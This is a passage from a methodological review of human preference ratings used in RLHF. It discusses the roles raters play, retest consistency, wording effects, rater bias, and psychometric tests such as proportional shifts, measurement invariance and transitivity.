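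where *c*ⱼ is 1 if rater *j* chooses A under those instructions and 0 otherwise. This is a composite in which every rater has a weight of 1/*n*.

In practice, the rule for combining the ratings is part of the definition too. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and rounded their average. Suppose five raters give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The average of all five is 0.4, which rounds to 0, a tie. The average of the three closest is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the dataset would record the second answer as better.

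This version fits how many raters work, because they apply a developer's guidelines rather than simply report what they like. Wang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to choose the shorter answer if the two seemed tied. In a tie, even a rater who enjoys long answers would therefore record a slight preference for the short one. One of their examples asks who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. Raters should prefer an answer that names the right winner but the wrong date and city over one that gets only the date and city right, because the user mainly asked about the winner. The raters also had to justify their choices without phrases such as "I think that".

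The task in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) depended even less on the raters' own wishes. Crowd workers earned one cent per comparison for choosing the answer that better matched a "user preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071) for helpfulness and verbosity. Their choices therefore did not measure how long they themselves wanted an answer to be.

### Coyne's three roles for raters

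If raters aren't reporting their own preferences, a developer needs another reason to follow their judgments. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons, each of which gives the rater a different role.

In the *extension* role, raters judge as the designers would if they had time to judge every case. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI's researchers selected contractors partly by how often the contractors' labels agreed with their own. If a rater and a designer disagree, the designer can overrule the rater.

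In the *evidence* role, raters know something the designers don't. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or help the designers find out what a community thinks, such as whether a song lyric is offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this role because the researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

In the *authority* role, raters decide a question as representatives of the public, a little like a legislature. Their judgment counts because of who they are, even if the question has no correct answer. Coyne's examples include *jury learning*, a method in which a developer chooses which groups of raters decide and in what proportions.

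Coyne doesn't discuss reflective and formative models, but the roles fit them in different ways.

| Role | What the ratings are about | Measurement model |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgment | Reflective |
| Evidence about facts | The fact | Reflective |
| Evidence about a community | The spread of opinion in the community | Reflective for each rater's opinion, composite for the community |
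| Authority | A decision that the raters make | Composite |

In the first two rows, everyone's ratings reflect the same thing, so disagreement is error and agreement between raters is a good sign. That thing is not the rater's own preference in either case. For example, a rater who likes cheerful answers but works for a designer who wants a neutral tone should choose the neutral answer, and the rater's own taste counts as a source of error. A reflective model can therefore fit a dataset well even though the ratings reveal only the designer's preference.

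Raters can provide evidence about a community in two ways. Some may be good at sensing what most people think, in which case their ratings reflect the general view. Others give their own opinions as members of a representative sample, and the developer counts those opinions. In the second case, Coyne argues that the developer should keep the percentages instead of recording only the majority's choice, because the developer wants to know how opinion is divided.

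Coyne thinks agreement statistics are inappropriate for this kind of evidence and for the authority role, since a vote can settle a question even if it splits 51 to 49.

Many instructions don't make the rater's role clear. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a contractor could read this as a request to apply company policy, the contractor's own standards or those of the community. If raters choose different interpretations, the tally combines guesses about the designers' wishes with opinions and votes. Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement between raters, but doesn't test the idea. A simple test would be to give randomly chosen groups of raters an explicit role and see whether agreement improves within each group.

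Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each kind of judgment, partly because helpfulness divides into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Coyne cites HelpSteer for this division, but HelpSteer's numbers support it only weakly, since correctness alone predicts helpfulness almost as well as all four attributes together. Coyne's stronger argument is that the reason for listening to raters differs between a question about a dose and a question about tone.

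### Whether the panel can be wrong

If helpfulness is just what the panel approves, the panel seemingly can't be wrong about it. Borsboom and colleagues similarly objected that operationalism leaves no true value for a test score to differ from. There are several replies to this objection.

A developer usually cares about a larger group than the few people who rated a given pair of answers. Suppose 60% of that group would choose answer A. A majority of three raters chosen randomly from the group would still choose B 35% of the time. Those results are measurement errors, even though the quantity being measured is only the share of people who approve of an answer.

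Raters can also fail to follow the procedure. When Hosking and colleagues paired an answer with one written for a different prompt, raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. The remaining cases probably include raters who weren't reading, and their scores don't measure approval under the instructions.

A reward model can also mispredict the panel's ratings. It scores answers no one has rated, and each score in effect predicts how the panel would rate the answer. The developer can check the prediction by having the panel rate it.

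These replies can't account for one kind of mistake. If a quality is defined as the verdict of the right people, reading both answers carefully and following the instructions, then their verdict can't be wrong about that quality. The developer can only conclude that it was the wrong quality to train on.

In an example from Movva and colleagues, voters on Arena often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 such pairs and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities didn't get measurably worse. The altered data are a false record of what Arena's voters approved, so the change makes sense only if the developer wanted something other than the voters' approval.

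So the objection limits what a developer can claim, but it doesn't refute the panel version. A developer can describe a score as "approved by these raters under these instructions" without further defense. If the developer calls the same score "helpfulness" or "safety", they have to show that the panel's approval is a good guide to that quality, which is again a question of validity.

### Whether the construct changes with the procedure

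The other objection is that a construct defined by a procedure changes whenever the procedure does. Scale AI and Translated supplied the raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI's raters, who judged general, scientific and coding prompts, mostly said that one answer was "better", while Translated's raters, who judged prompts in other languages, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers more alike. If the training explains the difference, a strict reading of the definition implies that the dataset contains two constructs under one name.

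Small changes to the guidelines may also affect feedback. Raters of coding answers mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their justifications, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. The researchers think this is because they had asked the coding raters to check whether the code had enough comments.

A defender of this view can accept that the construct changes and insist only that developers disclose the change. A school that raises the weight of the exam from 60% to 70% changes what its grades mean, and it can publish the new rule. But it still can't compare this year's grades directly with last year's, and developers routinely make a similar comparison when they train one model on several datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that datasets with opposite preferences may cancel each other out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

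Alternatively, the developer can define the construct over a range of procedures, such as approval by American adults under any clear wording of the question. Differences between wordings then count as error, while switching to Canadian adults changes the construct. This definition is less arbitrary, and the developer can test whether the same answers win under each wording.

However, the more often such tests succeed, the weaker the case for calling the construct purely formative. If the same answers keep winning under many wordings and with new raters, the agreement needs an explanation. An obvious one is that the raters share a preference, though a shared bias could also explain it. If the winners change with the wording, the developer has to narrow the definition to the wordings that produce the same winners.

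## Whether raters give the same answer when asked again or asked differently

If raters have stable preferences, they should mostly reverse their choices on pairs of answers they find nearly equal, and rewording the question without changing its meaning should not affect how often they choose each answer. If raters construct preferences while answering, they may be just as consistent when the question is asked the same way, but changing its wording or the questions before it should shift many raters' answers in the same direction.

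If quality is defined as a panel's approval under certain instructions, only the panel's totals need to be repeatable, not each rater's choices. If a trivial rewording changed those totals, the definition would still hold, but the scores would apply only to the exact wording used.

### How much disagreement a fixed preference allows

Random utility models allow for some reversals even when a preference is fixed. If a rater picks answer A 80% of the time, the chance that two judgments of the same pair agree is

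$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$$

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored facts about them, happens to report the same figure for real raters. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. A model wrote both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Ten participants judged some of their pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

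The last column of the table gives the choice probability that would produce each level of agreement if that probability were the same for every pair.

| First judgment | Same answer favored again | Agreement | Implied choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

Agreement was higher for strong preferences, as both the stable-preference view and the constructed-preference view predict. In Zaller and Feldman's surveys, people whose considerations all favored one side were also the most likely to repeat their answers. With so few comparisons, the 15-point difference could also be due to chance.

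Some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals. Participants could answer that the two responses were about the same, and the researchers don't say how they counted a tie the second time. Ties made up 18% of the study's main judgments, so they could account for a good part of the disagreement.

Raters would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they had fixed preferences on 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest because they had no preference. A third judgment wouldn't distinguish this from an 80% preference on every pair, because all three choices would match 52% of the time in both cases. Four choices would all match 44% of the time with the mix of fixed and random choices, and 41% of the time with the 80% preference. Detecting that difference would take roughly 2,300 pairs, each judged four times.

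The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on pairs where participants had called one option "much better". The retest can't show whether the "slightly better" judgments were random or reflected weak preferences, so it's unclear whether excluding them removed noise or discarded real information.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets that other researchers had collected. PRISM's participants scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. PluriHarms's participants used a similar scale to score how harmful it would be to fulfill a request. Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts judged by the same rater. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation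 of such differences.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Mean difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |

Neither percentage cleanly measures how often raters contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, so the rater may have liked one better.

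The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. In a robustness check on a much larger set of 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. That rate was about the same for identical prompts as for loosely related ones, which suggests that it mostly reflects differences between the answers. The median and mean for PRISM in the table probably come from this larger set, because if only 19.9% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by at least about 59 points on average to produce a mean of 23.7.

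All 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, a rater saw the difference the researchers expected in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases.

The clearest cases are 44 from PRISM in which a rater gave different scores to the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a correct answer about burying a geocache at both 89 and 15. Differences this large are hard to explain as a stable preference plus ordinary noise.

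Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected all 44 because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how common each type is. For example, a rater might score a hundred greetings consistently and be included in this analysis only because of one exception.

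They also reject the idea that the raters were merely careless, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. But someone can pass an attention check and still pay little attention to a greeting. The context may also have differed, since PRISM's scores come from conversations, and a rater may judge the same reply differently after a different exchange.

### The same request in different words

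Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to differ only in wording. Raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%).

| Subject of the request | Mean score, first wording | Mean score, second wording | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
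| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The means matter more than the individual differences for comparing the views. On the request about the app, more than a fifth of the raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the increases and decreases almost canceled out. Random error would produce this pattern. The scores for the Goldman Sachs requests were so close to zero that they could differ only slightly.

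Of the three requests, only the reactor request had a mean score that changed much with the wording. Scores were 14.9 points lower on average for the second version, and one rater went from 100 to 0. Constructed preferences could explain this, because the first version mentions ignoring alarms, which may bring danger to mind more easily than the second version's technical language. But the two versions may not be equivalent. The first asks how to speed up the nuclear reaction rapidly and the second asks how to get the most power, so a rater could reasonably think the first is more dangerous. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

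Also, no rater scored the same PluriHarms wording twice, so we don't know how many scores would have differed by more than 30 points without any rewording.

In the four pairs of prompts where Ghafouri and colleagues expected a difference, raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 comparisons (7.9%). For example, one rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers interpret such cases as non-attitudes but concede that some raters may have unusual values. Misreading a prompt or moving the slider the wrong way would also produce such scores.

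The researchers also surveyed 15 people, who scored two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The average shift in a pair's mean was 17.7 points, and one of the two shifts was statistically significant. Yet they report that only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any score by 15 points or more. Two people could hardly move the means that far, so the survey adds little evidence.

### Are consistent raters stricter?

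Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency biases the overall results. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters above it. Across raters, the ratio and the mean harm score correlated at −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are also more permissive.

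But the ratio doesn't involve any repeated judgments. It is low for raters who score everything within a theme alike, and higher for those who distinguish mild from serious privacy violations. The 100-point limit can also make strict raters look more consistent. Suppose two raters have completely stable views and both score five harmless prompts at 0. On five privacy prompts, the lenient rater gives 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The strict rater would score each prompt 30 points higher but can't go above 100, so gives 70, 80, 90, 100 and 100.

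The lenient rater's ratio is 0.23 and the strict rater's is 0.08, although neither has contradicted themselves. Part of this difference comes from the ceiling, which pushes the strict rater's highest scores closer together. The rest comes from the high scores for harmful prompts, which are further from the zeros and so increase the variance in the denominator. Some of the 13-point gap could therefore come from the measure itself. Repeating the same prompts would show whether strict raters really are more consistent.

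The gap is between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so it overstates the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points, because that mean lies midway between the means of the two halves.

The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the roughly 150 prompts in PluriHarms. They got these labels by simulating panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of more consistent raters changed the label for 17 prompts, and panels of less consistent raters changed it for 11. The published figure seems to combine both simulations, since 17 and 11 make 28, which is 18.7% of 150. Keeping only the more consistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

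Some labels would flip whichever raters the researchers removed, because a panel of five can produce either label when a prompt's scores fall on both sides of 50. Removing random halves of the raters would show how many labels flip this way. Ghafouri and colleagues describe whether filtering improves a reward model as an open question. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a rater's ratio, so a developer could not use these traits to screen raters in advance.

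### Raters who miss a swapped answer

Wu presented rejected answers to raters as their own choices and asked them for reasons. The raters missed 91% of these swaps. Each of the 50 raters saw four swaps among 20 comparisons of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and 39 of them missed all four. The original experiment of this kind, which used photographs of faces, found a similar rate of 87%.

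Participants may have forgotten which unfamiliar text they picked. Many pairs were probably also close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original choices only 56.1% of the time.

The justifications help separate memory from preference. Wu used AI models to sort them by which answer they described, then checked the results.

| Justification | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
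| Describes the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

In 69 cases, participants gave reasons that fit the answer they had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. One praised an answer for its detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original contained. These participants seem to have remembered why they chose an answer and not noticed the swap, which fits a lapse of attention better than a lack of preference. The 42 cases in which participants praised the substitute are better evidence that they could invent reasons, but even these participants may have had a preference when they chose.

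Nine participants noticed something but never objected to a swap, and described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have doubted their memory or assumed that the website had made a mistake.

Asking participants to choose again, with both answers side by side, would have been a better test. People with a stable preference should return to their original choice, while people who infer their preference from what they supposedly chose should favor the substitute. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swaps changed people's voting intentions and their later choices between faces. Those results support the idea that preferences are constructed in those settings, but Wu's experiment didn't ask participants to choose again between chatbot answers.

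### Changing what raters see, learn and believe

Checking whether a rater gives the same answer to two wordings of a question can largely hide an effect of wording. Suppose a rater picks A 80% of the time with one wording and 60% with another. Two judgments with the same wording agree 68% of the time for the first and 52% for the second, an average of 60%. Judgments with different wordings agree 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time. The wording shifts the choices by 20 points but reduces agreement by only 4. If a researcher instead assigns raters to the two wordings at random and compares how often each group picks A, the difference will be the full 20 points.

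Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran several randomized experiments. After learning the scoring rules, participants watched a vehicle move around a grid and chose between two short paths. Each move subtracted a point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. One path might collect coins while leading away from the goal, and another might head straight for it. The first has earned more points so far, but the second reflects better decisions. The researchers tried to get participants to judge by one standard or the other.

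| What the researchers changed | People per group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's points, or how far its decisions fell short of the best | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards either standard |
| Taught people to calculate one of these | 10 | Clear shift towards either standard |
| Taught this in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Clear shift towards points only |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small shift towards points, no clear shift towards decisions |

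The researchers reworded "Which path do you prefer?" as either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version of the game with random events, they asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider where the vehicle would end up, but the question instead made people's choices fit the decision standard significantly better.

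The choices changed while the points stayed the same, which shows that a choice depends on more than the value of the options. A developer who assumes the wrong rule for turning values into choices will therefore infer the wrong values. But the experiments are weaker evidence that raters lack stable preferences. The researchers supplied the values, and someone with firm views could answer a question about immediate outcomes differently from one about good decisions, because the two questions have different meanings. The difference between the standards also matters most for sequences of actions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that it largely disappears when raters judge single chatbot answers.

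What raters believe about the system they are training can also affect their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) told participants that their choices would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious.

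People who had seen the crash were more likely to favor caution than people who had seen good driving (*p* = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers analyzed only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

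A stable preference could produce this result. Someone who always wants the car to arrive quickly and safely should encourage a car that drives well to go faster and one that drives badly to be careful. Raters of chatbots might similarly favor cautious answers if they believe the model often makes things up. The reward model would learn a preference for caution whether raters valued caution itself or only doubted the model's accuracy, because its training data includes their choices but not their beliefs.

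### Scoring compared with choosing

The classic evidence that the form of a question can change which option people prefer comes from students who chose one bet over another but set a lower price on the one they chose. A similar test for AI outputs would have raters score a set of answers one at a time and also choose between them.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on composition, color and other qualities. Five experts judged each painting, both by scoring it from 1 to 5 and by comparing it with others in pairs. They agreed more when comparing paintings than when scoring them. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores.

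This doesn't show whether an expert's scores and choices rank the paintings in the same order. Two experts could agree closely with each other under both methods even if the methods favored different paintings. The coarse scale may partly explain the higher agreement, because five possible scores for 50 paintings leave many ties. Zhao and colleagues say that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments, but doing so would not make the scale finer.

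Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and rankings from the same people disagreed on a substantial share of items. This disagreement could be noise, but if it ran in a consistent direction, it would be evidence that the preferences were constructed. For example, raters might give higher scores to long answers when rating them separately but choose short ones when they saw both together.

### A bias from the rater's state

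Asking a rater the same question twice under the same conditions can also miss influences that are present both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressing or stressful work may change what raters prefer, and that raters under sustained strain may favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

Suppose strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. Its overall share rises by

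$$0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.03$$

An even split becomes 53 to 47, a Bradley–Terry difference of about 0.12. More ratings under the same conditions won't remove this shift. If the strain lasts for weeks, a retest three days later may show high agreement because the rater will be in much the same state.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of this bias among people who rate chatbot answers, and the paper's own numbers are illustrative. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. They make two testable predictions. Raters should increasingly favor unconditional validation as they see more distressing material, and models trained on their ratings should show the effect mainly on prompts about distress or loneliness. Testing the first prediction would require records of each rater's work, which companies rarely publish.

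If the predicted shift appeared, it could be a temporary bias on top of a stable preference or a new preference formed under strain. Raters could be shown their conflicting choices after a rest, as in Kahneman's test. If most stood by the choice they had made when rested, that would favor the temporary bias explanation, though being rested could also affect which choice they stand by.

### Findings that separate the views

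The strongest evidence against stable preferences would be a shift in one direction after a change that gives raters no reason to choose differently. Neither the 68% retest agreement nor the missed swaps meet this standard. The reactor request and the question about immediate outcomes come closer, but in both cases the new wording may have changed the meaning. The driving experiment gave raters a good reason to change their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets are more convincing than any of these, because both tasks should have produced the same order and random error couldn't explain the results.

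There is also little evidence for stable preferences. If raters have them, they should rarely reverse strong preferences, but the only support for this in these studies is the difference between "slightly" and "much" better in 75 comparisons. None of the studies compares retests on factual errors with retests on matters of taste, such as the goldfish poems.

One experiment could test both predictions. Researchers would randomly assign raters to one of two wordings of a question that independent judges consider equivalent. Everyone would judge the same pairs of responses twice, several weeks apart, with some raters switching wordings for the second round. Reversals among raters who kept the same wording would show how much noise there is, and a difference between the groups' first-round choices would show the effect of wording. Including both pairs with factual errors and pairs of poems would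 show whether the results depend on the task.

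## Whether one latent variable can account for the pattern of ratings

When raters score an answer for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the scores usually rise and fall together. The reflective model explains this with one latent variable that causes all three scores. The tetrad condition checks whether the correlations have the pattern this model implies, but a stricter test is to change the answers and see whether every rating moves by the amount the model predicts.

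### Shifts in proportion to the loadings

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) distinguishes a basic latent factor model from a structural one. The basic model only describes how the ratings correlate. The structural model also assumes that everything else affects the ratings only through the latent variable, and that the ratings have no effects. Researchers often confirm the basic model and then assume the structural one.

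The structural model has a testable consequence, even though nobody observes the latent variable. Suppose a change in the answers raises the average of the latent variable ξ by Δ. Each rating is *x*ᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ, and the change can reach it only through ξ, so its average rises by λᵢΔ. Dividing each rating's shift by its loading must therefore give the same Δ:

$$\frac{\text{shift in } x_i}{\lambda_i} = \frac{\text{shift in } x_j}{\lambda_j}$$

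Suppose ratings of helpfulness and correctness load 0.8 and 0.6 on a single latent variable. A developer adds bullet points to a random half of a set of answers, and helpfulness ratings are 0.24 standard deviations higher for that half. If the one-factor model is right, the latent variable must have risen by 0.24/0.8 = 0.30, so correctness ratings must rise by 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. If they don't change, the model is wrong. With about 410 independent ratings of each version, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy.

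If correctness ratings do rise by 0.18, the model is not ruled out. But bullet points don't make the statements in an answer any truer, so the latent variable would look more like a general impression of the answer, as in the halo effect, than like its quality.

The developer needs at least three kinds of rating to estimate the loadings. With only two, the developer can still run a version of the test that doesn't use loadings, if there are at least three groups of answers. Suppose adding bullet points raises helpfulness by 0.24 and correctness by 0.18, and in a third group the developer corrects a factual error. If a single latent variable accounts for the ratings and the correction raises helpfulness by 0.40, it must raise correctness by 0.30. A rise of 0.60 in correctness would rule out a single latent variable, whatever the loadings are.

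#### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both versions to the Satisfaction With Life Scale, using data from the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. The table shows how the risk of death over four years differed between people with high and low scores on each item, after adjustment for health, income, personality and many other factors.

| Item | Relative risk of death |
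|---|---|
| "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | 0.75 |
| "The conditions of my life are excellent" | 0.79 |
| "I am satisfied with my life" | 0.72 |
| "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" | 0.85 |
| "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" | 0.98 |

The version that uses loadings gave a test statistic of 57.25 for 12,135 people (*p* = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). If a structural model were correct, the statistic would be about 4 on average. This version assumes that the items' errors are independent, and could reject a correct model if they aren't. The researchers therefore ran the other version on 10,362 people, divided into four groups by whether they had died and whether they had exercised at least once a week. The statistic was 141.73, compared with an expected value of about 8.

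Neither result depends on life satisfaction prolonging life. Even if illness makes people less satisfied and kills them, under the structural model the link between death and each item must run through the latent variable, so the differences must still be proportional to the loadings.

A developer could therefore also run the test on existing ratings, without an experiment. HelpSteer2, for instance, has ratings of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are enough to estimate loadings. The developer could compare answers that contain lists with answers that don't. The calculation would have to allow for raters who each scored many answers, because the published test assumes independent observations. Nobody appears to have run the test on human ratings of AI outputs.

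#### What a rejection leaves open

If bullet points raise helpfulness ratings but not correctness ratings, there may be several latent variables. For example, raters may perceive readability and accuracy separately, and bullet points may improve only readability. The developer could test this too, because with five ratings and two latent variables, the shifts in the ratings would still have to follow a pattern determined by the loadings, though a less restrictive one.

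Alternatively, the bullet points may affect the helpfulness rating directly. If the guidelines describe a helpful answer as well formatted, raters may add a point for bullets without thinking any better of the answer. The developer could remove that line from half of the raters' copies and see whether the effect disappears. A third possibility is that helpfulness is a composite, and the bullet points improved one of its parts. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt note that the test can't distinguish between such explanations, and that a latent variable and its indicators may both have effects.

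Dropping the item that doesn't fit doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the four remaining life-satisfaction items might have similar links with mortality but different links with something else. Likewise, a set of ratings may respond proportionally to bullet points but not to a friendlier tone. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would accept a structural model as a reasonable approximation only after it had passed tests with many different causes and outcomes.

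### Whether a question measures the same thing in different groups

Retests won't reveal that some raters take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean emotionally supportive. *Measurement invariance* is the property that an item relates to the construct in the same way in every group. For group *g*, the reflective equation becomes

$$x_i = \nu_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\xi + \delta_i$$

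where ν is the average rating when ξ is zero. Invariance requires ν and λ to be the same in all groups.

Suppose ξ is how informative an answer is, and "helpful" has a loading of 0.8 among raters who take the word to mean "informative" and 0.2 among those who take it to mean "supportive". Making an answer one standard deviation more informative raises its helpfulness ratings by 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. If the groups are equally large, the developer sees an average rise of 0.5, which describes neither group. The developer might also conclude that the second group cares less about information, when its members may value it just as much and have been rating how supportive the answer was.

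Ghafouri and colleagues point out that if raters value different things, it may make sense to personalize the model, but if they understand the question differently, the developer should fix the question.

To test invariance, researchers need several questions about each construct, such as whether the answer is accurate, complete and informative. They first let the loadings differ between groups, then force them to be equal and check whether the model fits significantly worse. They do the same for ν. If only the item "helpful" differs between groups, its wording is probably the problem. Researchers also have to know which raters belong to which group, but they can't tell in advance who reads "helpful" as supportive. Age or country may be a poor proxy for this, so Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria.

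Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected the kind of sample needed to test for measurement invariance. In their study, 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain evaluated 28 models on five dimensions. Age was the main source of disagreement, and some models ranked quite differently in different age groups. But both explanations could produce such differences, and five dimensions with one question each would not be enough to separate them. Participants also declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner, so some dimensions may contain little variation to analyze. No test of measurement invariance appears to have been published for human feedback on chatbot answers.

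Such a test would complement the test of proportional shifts, because a question can have the same loading in every group even when bullet points affect its ratings in a way that the latent variable can't explain.

### Whether the ratings have anything else in common

*Local independence* means that the latent variable accounts for all the association between indicators. Among answers with the same value of ξ, knowing the helpfulness rating should not help predict the correctness rating.

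In the bullet-point example, loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.48. Suppose the developer has estimated these loadings with the help of other ratings, but the observed correlation is 0.70. The correlation that remains after accounting for the latent variable is

$$\frac{0.70-0.48}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.6^2)}} = \frac{0.22}{0.48} \approx 0.46$$

Something else must connect the two ratings. It could be HelpSteer's overlapping definitions of helpfulness and correctness, or a rater's wish to make neighboring answers on the form look consistent. Researchers often respond by letting selected pairs of errors correlate until the model fits. Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, call this process uncontrolled and ad hoc, and it makes the final fit much less informative.

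The same assumption applies to choices. Once the Bradley–Terry model has given two answers their scores, each vote between them should be like a separate toss of the same weighted coin. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes on Arena varied 71% more than this in data from 2023 and 2024, and 13% more in a smaller release from 2025. Dependence between votes would produce extra variation, but so would wrong predictions for some pairs. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of local independence for attribute ratings of AI answers.

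### Cycles within and between raters

Researchers can use pairwise choices to test whether the options fit on one scale. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) defines a minimal requirement: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. Both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model imply this because they give each option one score, and scores can be ordered.

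Even a single rater who follows a sensible rule perfectly can make choices that no single score per answer can represent. Suppose answer A is the shortest and least accurate, C is the longest and most accurate, and B is halfway between them in accuracy. The rater picks the shorter answer unless the gap in accuracy is large. They choose A over B and B over C, but C over A, because only the gap between A and C is large enough to outweigh length.

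Pooling ratings can produce the same cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this example, the Condorcet paradox, to compare training methods. A reflective model could fit each rater perfectly, but no single scale could represent the majority preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that even when one answer beats all the others, the rest can form a cycle.

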